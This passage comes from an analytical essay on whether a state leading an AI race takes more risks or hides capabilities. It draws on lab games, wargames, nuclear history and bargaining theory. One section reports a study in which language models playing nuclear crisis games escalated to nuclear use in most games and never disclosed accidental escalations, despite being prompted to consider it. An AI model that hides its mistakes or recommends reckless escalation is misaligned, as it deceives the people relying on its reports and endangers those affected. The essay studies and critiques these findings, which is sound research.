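| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Fernández Domingos and Han report a significance test only for the first row, so the other three could be noise. The difference between players who had just chosen Safe and those who had just chosen Unsafe is better supported, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.016 in the two versions. Being ahead seems to make players who are already careful less likely to take risks, while leaders who have just taken a risk are, if anything, more likely to take another.

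### Why the leaders were not typical leaders

Both players make the same number of moves, so a player can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. This could hide a calming effect of being ahead, because habitual risk-takers would end up in the lead and keep taking risks. A cleaner experiment would assign head starts at random.

The payoffs also give the two sides different reasons to be careful, because setbacks hit only players who win or tie. Someone who is certain to lose earns 1.4 units more by choosing Unsafe in any round, with no risk. The paper's title attributes unsafe play to falling behind, and its text mentions a fear of falling behind, but some of those players may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more without risk.

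A player who is certain to win is in the opposite position. In a ten-round race in the 90 percent group, a winner who has already chosen Unsafe five times would raise the chance of a setback from 45 to 54 percent by choosing it again. With total earnings of around 115 units, the extra risk would reduce expected earnings by about 10 units, while the choice would add 1.4. In the 10 percent group, the extra risk would reduce expected earnings by only about 1 unit, roughly what the choice would add.

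In two of the three groups, a clear leader had a strong reason to play Safe, but the effect of a lead is barely visible in the data. This may be partly because few players felt sure of winning, since after round five nobody knew how many rounds were left.

The experiment also leaves out harm to other people. Only the winner loses earnings from a setback in this game, whereas a disaster hits both states equally in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. An AI company or an army that cuts corners can hurt people who had no say in the race, and if it doesn't bear all of the harm, it has less reason to slow down than these players did. A real laggard can also cause an accident without winning. The game therefore probably overstates the calming effect of a lead and understates the harm from the laggard's risks.

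Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players gradually imitate successful strategies. The four strategies are always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the opponent's last move, and starting Unsafe and then copying. The most successful strategy is always playing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying at 90 percent. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. But none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the fit is not evidence that a lead matters.

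Players in a twenty-minute game with a £2 prize are in a very different position from a government with generals, budgets and elections. Imitation is the finding most likely to carry over, because the effect is large and appears in every version of the main regression that tests for it. If governments behave the same way, rivals will soon copy a leader that takes visible risks.

### Does feeling powerful make people bolder?

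Some psychologists have found that power makes people take more risks. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) reported that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about dangers and readier to take risks, including when the researchers had prompted the feeling. In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, Fast and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful also made people too sure that their judgements were accurate. Both results fit the first step of the worry, that a side that is far ahead takes more risks.

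One of Anderson and Galinsky's five studies is evidence against the second link, in which the leader discloses less. People who felt powerful revealed more about their own interests in face-to-face negotiations, which was one of the risks they took.

Attempts to replicate related research have had mixed results. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated a well-known experiment on "power poses" with about 200 people. The poses made people feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks. This result doesn't refute the earlier studies that made people feel powerful in other ways, but it is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

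Feeling powerful is also different from leading a race. A manager who controls other people's pay has little to fear from them, but a president whose country is six months ahead in AI may be very worried about the rival behind it.

### Wargames with human players

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build "radically transformative AI". An independent expert questioned the three senior facilitators, who identified twelve recurring patterns from almost 200 hours of play.

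In one of these patterns, the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators say that races often end in this kind of preventive attack. The danger in these games comes from the losing bloc, even if the leader has done nothing reckless. The losing bloc has to believe that a deployment is coming before it can try to stop one, so being able to read the signs may not make a rival less dangerous.

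Secrecy was common in the games, and not only among leaders. Theft of AI models and algorithms was among the most common events. Technology firms stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

The games provide less evidence about how a secure leader behaves, because several teams frequently reached radically transformative AI at the same time. None of the twelve patterns compares a large lead with a small one, so they can't show whether a bigger lead would have made the leader calmer or the laggard more desperate.

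Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the facilitators' memories and write "often" without giving a count. Intelligence Rising is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may arrive expecting a catastrophe. The three facilitators write that running the games made them considerably more worried about a war over AI, but their worry is not separate evidence that such a war is likely. The game is more useful for finding moves that planners may have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely a real government would be to make them.

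### Nuclear crises between language models

Language models can play more wargames than officials have time for, and they write down their reasons as they play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

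Each turn, both sides choose at the same time from 30 options that range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They also announce their intentions, and they are free to lie. The side that picks the more violent option gains territory, and gains more if the difference is larger. A side wins outright once its lead in territory reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side with more territory when time runs out wins. Once a side makes nuclear threats or uses nuclear weapons, it has a 5 to 15 percent chance each turn of an accident that makes its action more violent than it chose.

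Payne kept the starting balance of power the same in every game. State A starts with 1,944 nuclear warheads to State B's 347, and State B has 140 army divisions to State A's 16. These games therefore can't show how a bigger lead would affect behavior.

State A is also the aggressor in every game. It had 34 of the 46 accidents, which suggests that it took nuclear-level actions much more often than State B. It may have done so because it had more warheads and used that advantage, which would fit the worry about a side that is ahead. It may also have done so because Payne cast it as the aggressor, or because its army was weaker. These explanations can't be separated with this design.

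In two of the seven scenarios, Payne told one side that it was a rising power and the other that it was in decline. Both sides found reasons to escalate. The rising power argued that it had to seize its chance, and the declining one that it must not look weak. Payne counts this as strong support for the theory that shifts in power cause wars. But in his briefings he had told the rising power that this was its moment and warned the declining one that backing down would bring challenges around the world, so the models' arguments largely repeated what they had read.

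### Leaders who relaxed too soon

The games are more useful for studying how a side behaves once it is ahead. According to Payne, models that were winning usually kept escalating instead of consolidating their gains. In one exception, Claude led by 2.28 points and kept up conventional pressure, partly to avoid the miscalculations that nuclear threats could cause. This is consistent with the rival claim about how a secure leader behaves.

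GPT-5.2's results show that a larger arsenal is worth little if nobody expects its owner to use it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models. Payne says it held 57 percent of the nuclear power in these games but acted with such restraint that its opponents treated escalation as safe.

GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all eight, compared with 17 percent of the games without a deadline. Payne thinks the deadline caused the difference, because a losing side had no later turn to recover. He admits he can't be sure, since only certain scenarios had deadlines. In one of these, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

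Some models that were ahead did not anticipate this. In the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to use only conventional forces out of fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

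Claude and Gemini had information about their opponent's recent moves and when the game would end. They wrote about the danger but still predicted restraint. The worry that laggards can't read the leader may therefore be misplaced, or at least incomplete, because in these games a leader with plenty of information misjudged a desperate laggard. The two cases are only examples, but leads were rarely safe in general, changing hands in 17 of the 21 games.

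The scoring made escalation attractive because more violent options gained territory, and territory decided the winner unless one side surrendered or both destroyed each other. This may be one reason no model used any of the eight options for giving ground. Some of Payne's totals also conflict. For example, he counts comeback victories in 8 games in one passage and 12 in another.

### Are language models any guide to governments?

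At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but no government has used one since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis. People making real nuclear decisions have also had far more to lose than a simulated game. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

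This makes the games a poor guide to what a president would do, though a better one to what an AI adviser might recommend. An adviser that treats a rival's restraint as weakness would be most dangerous to a government that is ahead, because it would encourage the government to press on just as the rival became desperate. Newer models may behave differently, and 21 games are too few to be confident about any one model.

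Accidents happened in 18 of the games. The side that had one knew it had not meant to escalate, and its instructions prompted it to consider telling the other side, but no model ever did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and in some games the side responsible then exploited its resulting reputation for recklessness. State A and State B both kept quiet about their accidents, so a model doesn't need to be ahead to hide its mistakes.

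## Have militarily dominant states taken more risks in the past?

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, a much clearer lead than any country has in AI today. The period is therefore a good test of whether having a lead makes a state take more coercive risk, meaning that it becomes bolder in its threats and use of force.

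Some Americans did want to exploit the atomic monopoly. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Gentile, writing about American war planning from 1945 to 1950, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. They kept quiet about their plans out of embarrassment, rather than because they had more secrets to protect from theft.

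The government never adopted the idea. Many officials thought a surprise attack was immoral, and the military case was also weak. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper calling for a huge rearmament, concluded that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The Department of Energy (1993) puts the American nuclear stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Even these low numbers overstate the usable arsenal. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission probably had enough parts for seven bombs, and nobody had fully assembled any of them.

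In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to work out what an atomic air offensive could achieve. As the historian Holloway recounts, the committee reported in May 1949 that attacking seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A year earlier, the United States had not had enough bombs to attack that many cities.

The monopoly was therefore not a decisive advantage in the sense used here. The Soviet Union couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it could have responded with its army, and American allies in Western Europe would have suffered most of the damage. Because a war might have gone badly for the United States, American restraint in these years is only weak evidence for the claim that a secure leader can safely be cautious.

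Very few people knew how small the US nuclear arsenal was. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) reproduces a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer. The government kept the early figures secret until 1993.

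This secrecy fits the second part of the worry, that a leading state discloses less, but not the usual reason given for it, because the secrecy hid how weak the leading state was. It also left members of Congress unable to judge what their country could risk.

### What the Soviet Union dared to do

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. At the time, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In the Pentagon's official history, Rearden describes the crisis as nearly leading to a military showdown.

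General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy through the Soviet blockade of Berlin. President Harry Truman chose to supply the city by air instead, so that the Soviet side would have to fire first to stop him. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union left the transport planes alone and lifted the blockade in May 1949.

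The side that was behind started this crisis, and the leader looked for a response that would not begin a war. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey explains why a state without nuclear weapons would challenge a state that has them. Using nuclear weapons has costs as well as benefits for their owner, and these costs give a weaker state some room to act. His core argument, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 13-5*, is that the weaker state doesn't believe its opponent will use the weapons and tries to keep the costs of using them higher than the benefits. Cutting off a city's coal was serious, but few Americans would have thought it justified an atomic attack.

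Avey finds similar behaviour in other cases. Egypt fought Israel in 1969–70 and again in 1973, despite Israel's nuclear arsenal. China confronted the United States in 1950, 1954 and 1958, before it had nuclear weapons, and Iraq did so under Saddam Hussein. Avey chose these cases to understand why such confrontations happen, so they can't show how often a nuclear monopoly deterred weaker states. But they do show that a huge lead doesn't reliably deter a weaker state, and that the weaker state's risk-taking may be quite calculated.

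### A lead that was running out

The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Only a month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date for that bomb was mid-1953.

Public calls for preventive war grew louder after that. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his remarks. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week.

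Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that interest in preventive war extended well beyond a few indiscreet officers. From 1949 to 1954, American officials worried constantly that they were losing their nuclear advantage, and some concluded that it would be better to fight a war now than later. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

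American power was also growing fast in these years, which weakens what looks like a strong argument that a shrinking lead is more dangerous than a secure one. The stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 841 in 1952, and Trachtenberg argues that this build-up mattered too. In the winter of 1950–51, officials thought the country was too weak for a general war and were careful not to widen the one in Korea. By 1953 they felt stronger and were more willing to escalate. The fear of losing the lead and the new ability to use it both encouraged escalation, and we can't tell from one episode how much each contributed.

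### Does superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on single episodes by counting many of them. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. He treats crises as brinkmanship, in which each side lets the danger of nuclear war grow until the other gives in. He argues that the superior side will accept more risk because it would suffer less in a war than its opponent. If he is right, this directly supports the first step in the worry, because the leader wins by being less afraid of disaster.

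In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) concluded that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence, which means using a threat to make a rival change something, rather than to deter it from acting in the first place. They argued that a nuclear state making demands rarely has vital interests at stake, usually has enough conventional forces to get its way, and would face an enormous international backlash if it used the bomb. They later developed this argument in a book.

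| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A crisis with nuclear-armed states on both sides | A threat demanding that another state change something |
| Number of cases | 20 crises, giving 52 observations | 210 threats, 50 of them by nuclear states |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads against the side with fewer | Nuclear states against all others |
| Result | The superior side won a little over half the time, the inferior side about one time in seven | Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, other states 32 percent |

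Kroenig counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so his 52 observations come from 26 pairs. Several pairs can also belong to the same crisis, so his evidence is weaker than 52 independent observations would be.

The success rates for Sechser and Fuhrmann come from *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book. It is safer to read them as showing no benefit from having nuclear weapons than as showing that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if we treat all the threats as independent. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target did no better, with a success rate of 16 percent.

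### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies measure different things. A crisis may contain a demand, a warning not to act, both or neither. Kroenig's list of crises includes the Soviet war scare of 1983, for example, in which the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann include threats that did not involve nuclear weapons, because they want to know whether simply having the weapons helps.

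Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that neither study tests nuclear threats. They looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon if it didn't get one. They found only ten since 1945 and count three as plausible successes: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. A success rate of 30 percent from ten cases is very uncertain. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

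The other problem is selection, because states choose which confrontations to enter and when to leave them. A weak state that doesn't care much about an issue will give way early, so the opponents who remain when the threats become serious are those strong or determined enough to resist. The success rate of threats made at that point is a poor measure of how much power the stronger side had to begin with.

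A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva uses a hypothetical example to show how a study of success rates could completely miss strong states' advantage. If strong states always demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time, the strong states get three times as much on average.

This example also suggests looking for risk-taking in the size of a state's demands. A leading state might use its extra power to demand more, until its demands are as likely to be refused as any other state's. It would then win no more often than other states, but it would be starting dangerous confrontations over larger demands. So the finding that threats from nuclear states usually fail doesn't mean that those states are cautious.

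*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) questions both the use of warhead counts to measure superiority and the assumption that governments know the balance. A count gives equal weight to a missile on a hidden submarine and a bomb on an exposed airfield. Officials who have never seen the true numbers can't base their decisions on them, as McMahon's complaint shows. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings partly to differences in how crises work, so the answer depends on which crises a researcher includes.

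### Do stronger states start more trouble?

The worry about AI depends more on whether leading states start more disputes than on whether they win them. Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, looked at how often states start military disputes by threatening, displaying or using force. On average, nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other states to start a dispute, and they were less likely to be involved in one at all. Suh accepts that nuclear weapons may have emboldened some states, and other researchers have argued that they emboldened Pakistan and South Africa.

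This is some of the best evidence against the first link, but it compares states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. France and the United States both count as nuclear-armed, although only the United States has had a chance of dominating its main rival. A nuclear state could also become more willing to escalate disputes without starting more of them.

*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, a second article by Suh (2023), examined the weaker side. States can see the military balance before they act, so if superiority frightened nuclear-armed opponents, they should start fewer crises against a superior state. Suh found no such reduction. This is consistent with what happened in Berlin, although the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb.

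*On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs, 2026) presents a model in which the nuclear balance can matter in war and a state might even escape the stalemate of mutual destruction. In the model, more nuclear capability clearly improves a state's security only in narrow circumstances. If the extra weapons increase the advantage of striking first, or if the stalemate is already fragile, they may win the state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Kroenig's statistics and his critics' caution could both be consistent with this, because a leading state can gain from its superiority in most crises and still be taking a risk that will look foolish if one of them goes wrong.

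President John F. Kennedy behaved differently during the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though the United States had a very large lead. In October 1962, it had more than seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and his administration had publicly disclosed American superiority in missiles a year earlier. Some of his advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. Kennedy clearly didn't believe that his lead made a nuclear war acceptable, but he still took a considerable risk, since ships and submarines could easily have clashed at the blockade line.

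### The only great power left

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no military equal. Nuno Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a world with a single great power is not peaceful. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. That period was less than a tenth of American history but contained more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

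His explanation has more to do with the position of weaker states than with arrogance in Washington:

1. A small state that is at odds with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it.
2. The dominant power can't convincingly promise to leave it alone, because nobody could enforce the promise.
3. The small state therefore tries to protect itself, perhaps by building nuclear weapons.
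4. The dominant power sees this as a threat, and may attack before the weapons are ready.

The dominant power could avoid some of these wars by withdrawing from the region, though Monteiro thinks the states there would then fight one another. He does not predict wars between great powers, since there is only one. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a world should be peaceful because nobody could hope to challenge the United States, so the most destructive kind of war would not happen. The two arguments are compatible, because Monteiro is counting wars and Wohlforth is thinking mainly of the largest ones.

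The figure of 13 years is weaker evidence than it seems. The years are 1991 (the war over Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo), and 2001 to 2011. The last eleven followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, which might have led to a war in Afghanistan even if the United States had had a rival. It is much harder to imagine the United States invading Iraq in 2003 if a Soviet army had been ready to defend it.

The United States also fought wars when it had a rival. About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War and 58,000 in Vietnam, compared with about 7,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan. Dominance may have made wars more frequent and, for the dominant side, much less deadly. Lower losses could be one reason the dominant side would fight more often.

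### Does force become easier to choose when it costs few lives?

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire. Its pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many air defences. Human Rights Watch counted around 500 civilian deaths from the bombing. President Bill Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops, so it is reasonable to think he would not have fought this war if he had expected heavy losses.

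During the campaign, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, but the intelligence staff who chose the target thought it was a Yugoslav arms agency. Precision weapons reduce misses but do not prevent mistakes in choosing targets, and this mistake killed citizens of a nuclear power that was not in the war.

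Armed drones removed the pilot from the aircraft. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Barack Obama, most of them by drones. The United States was not officially at war with any of these countries, and it's hard to believe it would have sent pilots or soldiers into them 563 times.

The increase has other possible causes, though. The Air Force and the CIA had few armed drones in Bush's first years, and some of the strikes probably replaced raids that would have put soldiers in danger. The number of strikes in Pakistan also fell from 128 in 2010 to 3 in 2016, while the drones kept improving. If low risk to the attacker were the main cause, the number should not have fallen so far. Pakistani anger, stricter American rules and a shortage of targets also seem to have mattered.

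Low losses can also weaken the checks on a leader at home. American law requires a president to end military action after 60 days, with a possible extension of 30, unless Congress approves it. In 2011 Obama continued operations in Libya past that limit without its approval. His administration told Congress that the law did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. The low risk of casualties reduced oversight in this case, which is a small piece of evidence that the first two links of the worry are connected.

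### Shooting down a drone

Drones can also make a crisis easier to stop. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), had national security professionals play through crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

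Six months later, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, in Baghdad. Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, and more than 100 of them suffered brain injuries. That night, an Iranian air defence unit that expected an American attack mistook an airliner leaving Tehran for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

The lack of a pilot helped in the first case because the United States could accept its own loss, but it did not reduce Iran's loss in the second. Unmanned weapons may make an attacker less worried about losing equipment, but the victim still judges an attack by who or what it hits.

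### What carries over to AI

The low risk to the attacker's own forces carries over most directly to military AI. Cyberattacks and drone swarms put no pilots in danger. But nearly all the evidence from drones and precision weapons concerns opponents who could do little damage to the American homeland. The United States struck Pakistan's border regions hundreds of times and did not try anything similar against Russia or China. Replacing soldiers with AI won't make it safe to attack a nuclear power unless AI also protects the attacker's cities.

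Governments would also be uncertain how long an AI lead will last, perhaps more so than with atomic bombs. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and intelligence analysts misjudged its end by about four years. Leads in AI models are now measured in months. A government with such a lead is more like the United States in 1949, watching its advantage disappear, than the United States in 1946. But even in four years, the American armed forces did not find a way to win a war with atomic bombs alone.

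Having time to decide protected leaders in past crises. Truman had weeks to decide what to do about Berlin, and Kennedy spent nearly a week choosing between an air strike and a blockade. Both used the time to find a less violent option than their generals first proposed. A leader may not have that time if AI systems carry out an attack, or recommend a response to one, in minutes.

A sudden AI breakthrough could also lead to a crisis in which one state does not know that its rival is superior, which has been very rare with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser think superiority affects the outcome most when it comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945, because the weaker side did not account for it when deciding to fight. Nuclear arsenals have since become too well known for this to happen often. A state could hide an AI capability much more easily, and its rival might then enter a confrontation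 it would otherwise have avoided.

The fear of a backlash applies less to military AI than the other reasons for nuclear restraint do. Sechser and Fuhrmann think this fear is one of the main reasons that nuclear threats lack credibility. There is no comparable taboo against cyberattacks or AI-guided drones, and armed forces already use both. A state that leads in AI would have fewer reasons to hold back than Truman did, at least until it used its lead against something its rival considered vital.

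## When does a stronger state hide a capability, and when does it show it?

In the 1960s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in both nuclear bombers and submarine tracking. It boasted about its bombers but hid its ability to track Soviet submarines. If being ahead made a state secretive, which is the second link of the worry, we would expect the United States to have hidden both.

According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), most weapons, such as tanks, still work after a rival learns about them, but some capabilities, which Green and Long call clandestine, may stop working altogether. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch by hacking and jamming. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them.

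A capability nobody knows about can't deter anybody. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told anyone. A government can tell its rival that it knows how to find the rival's submarines, but the rival may think it is bluffing. If the government proves the claim, the rival learns what to fix.

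### Replacing and countering

Green and Long suggest that governments weigh two things: how easily they could replace the capability, and how easily the rival could counter it.

The United States hid CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s, because the flaws it would have exploited were probably fairly easy for the Soviet Union to repair. According to East German intelligence sources, the programme would have interfered with the Soviet Union's command of its forces, including the nuclear ones.

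By contrast, the United States revealed a capability in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages from the Soviet air defences to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. This showed that American intelligence could listen in, but the ability was hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, whose air defence forces were slow to change.

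*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) applies these conditions to long peacetime rivalries. Most earlier research had concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) explains why peacetime can be different. In a crisis, armed forces may soon need every advantage they have. In peacetime, a government also wants to win allies and discourage its rival, so it may give up some military advantage to look strong.

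A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and apparently fed Soviet spies false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Another possible benefit, according to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, is that a rival that only partly understands a weapon may spend money on the wrong defences.

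Secrecy has drawbacks for the side that keeps it. Green and Long describe classified wargames where many players weren't allowed to know about the most secret programmes and had to trust that they would work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes points out that a weapon may perform badly, or not at all, if its crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. A leading state that hides a new AI system from most of its own officers would therefore take more operational risk.

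### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is American anti-submarine warfare, which threatened the Soviet Union's second strike.

In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines. Its leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring then revealed the capability, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. After the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker and his accomplices, the Navy's top officer said that anti-submarine warfare was the area of greatest potential damage (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

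*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an article on American intelligence, argues that most outside analysts have greatly underestimated how well the United States could track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War.

By the mid-1980s American officials were saying openly how they would use this ability. According to the Submarine Force Museum, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, published a strategy that included sinking them during a non-nuclear war. But the Navy waited until 2000 to reveal some details of how it had followed the Soviet submarines.

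This case fits the two conditions fairly well. The Soviet Union already knew a good deal from its spies, and its newer missiles had enough range for its submarines to stay near home, protected by ships and aircraft. The United States therefore had less to lose by revealing its capability, as long as it kept its methods secret.

The officials may not have revealed anything new. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed congressional hearings and official reports from 1970 to 1985. Officials had often described operations near Soviet home waters, and had said their forces could not tell attack submarines from missile submarines. The Carter administration denied any plan to hunt missile submarines, but Perse doubts that Moscow believed it. He concludes that Watkins only said openly what officials had implied for years.

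Watkins hoped the threat would make nuclear escalation less attractive by shifting the nuclear balance during the war. It could also have made escalation more attractive, because a government that is losing its missile submarines one by one may decide to fire the rest while it still can.

### Why don't rivals just tell each other?

Hiding strength can lead to a war that neither side would have chosen with full knowledge. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the argument with an example of two states dividing $100. Either state can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the full $100.

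If the first state believes it would win with probability *p*, it expects war to be worth 100*p* − 20 dollars. If the second believes it would win with probability *r*, it expects 100*r* − 20. They can agree on a division only if these amounts total no more than $100, which means *p* + *r* can be at most 1.4. When their estimates agree, *p* + *r* is 1 and they have $40 of room for a deal. When both feel certain of victory, each wants at least $80 and no deal is possible.

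Fearon argues that two sensible governments could avoid war by sharing what they know, but don't because each gains from misleading the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. A claim to be strong is therefore not credible on its own, since a weak state would make the same claim. The state has to back it with a costly action that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this can make war more likely.

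Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. With the costs in the $100 example, no deal would be possible once Russia put its chances above 90 percent. Japan looked weaker, but it had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

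Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, thinks this problem is often smaller than Fearon suggests, because soldiers and leaders have found many inexpensive ways to reveal their strength convincingly. A state can invite a foreign officer to watch an exercise, for instance. That wouldn't have helped Japan, whose plan depended on surprise.

In Fearon's argument, the states start out with secrets. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) start with two states that have none and choose how much to arm before they bargain. They find that both states have reasons to keep each other unsure of exactly how strong they are, even though this creates a risk of war.

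Suppose a rival can't see a state's arsenal but is sure it contains 100 missiles, so it offers terms good enough to avoid war with a state that strong. The state could save money by building only 50 and still get the same terms. The rival can work this out, so some doubt will remain unless someone can check the arsenal. This reasoning applies to both sides, so it doesn't predict that the leader will be more secretive.

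### Bluffing about missiles

The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range nuclear weapons in the 1950s and worked hard to appear ahead. At an air show in 1955, it flew the same bombers past foreign officers again and again, and the officers counted each pass as new aircraft. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

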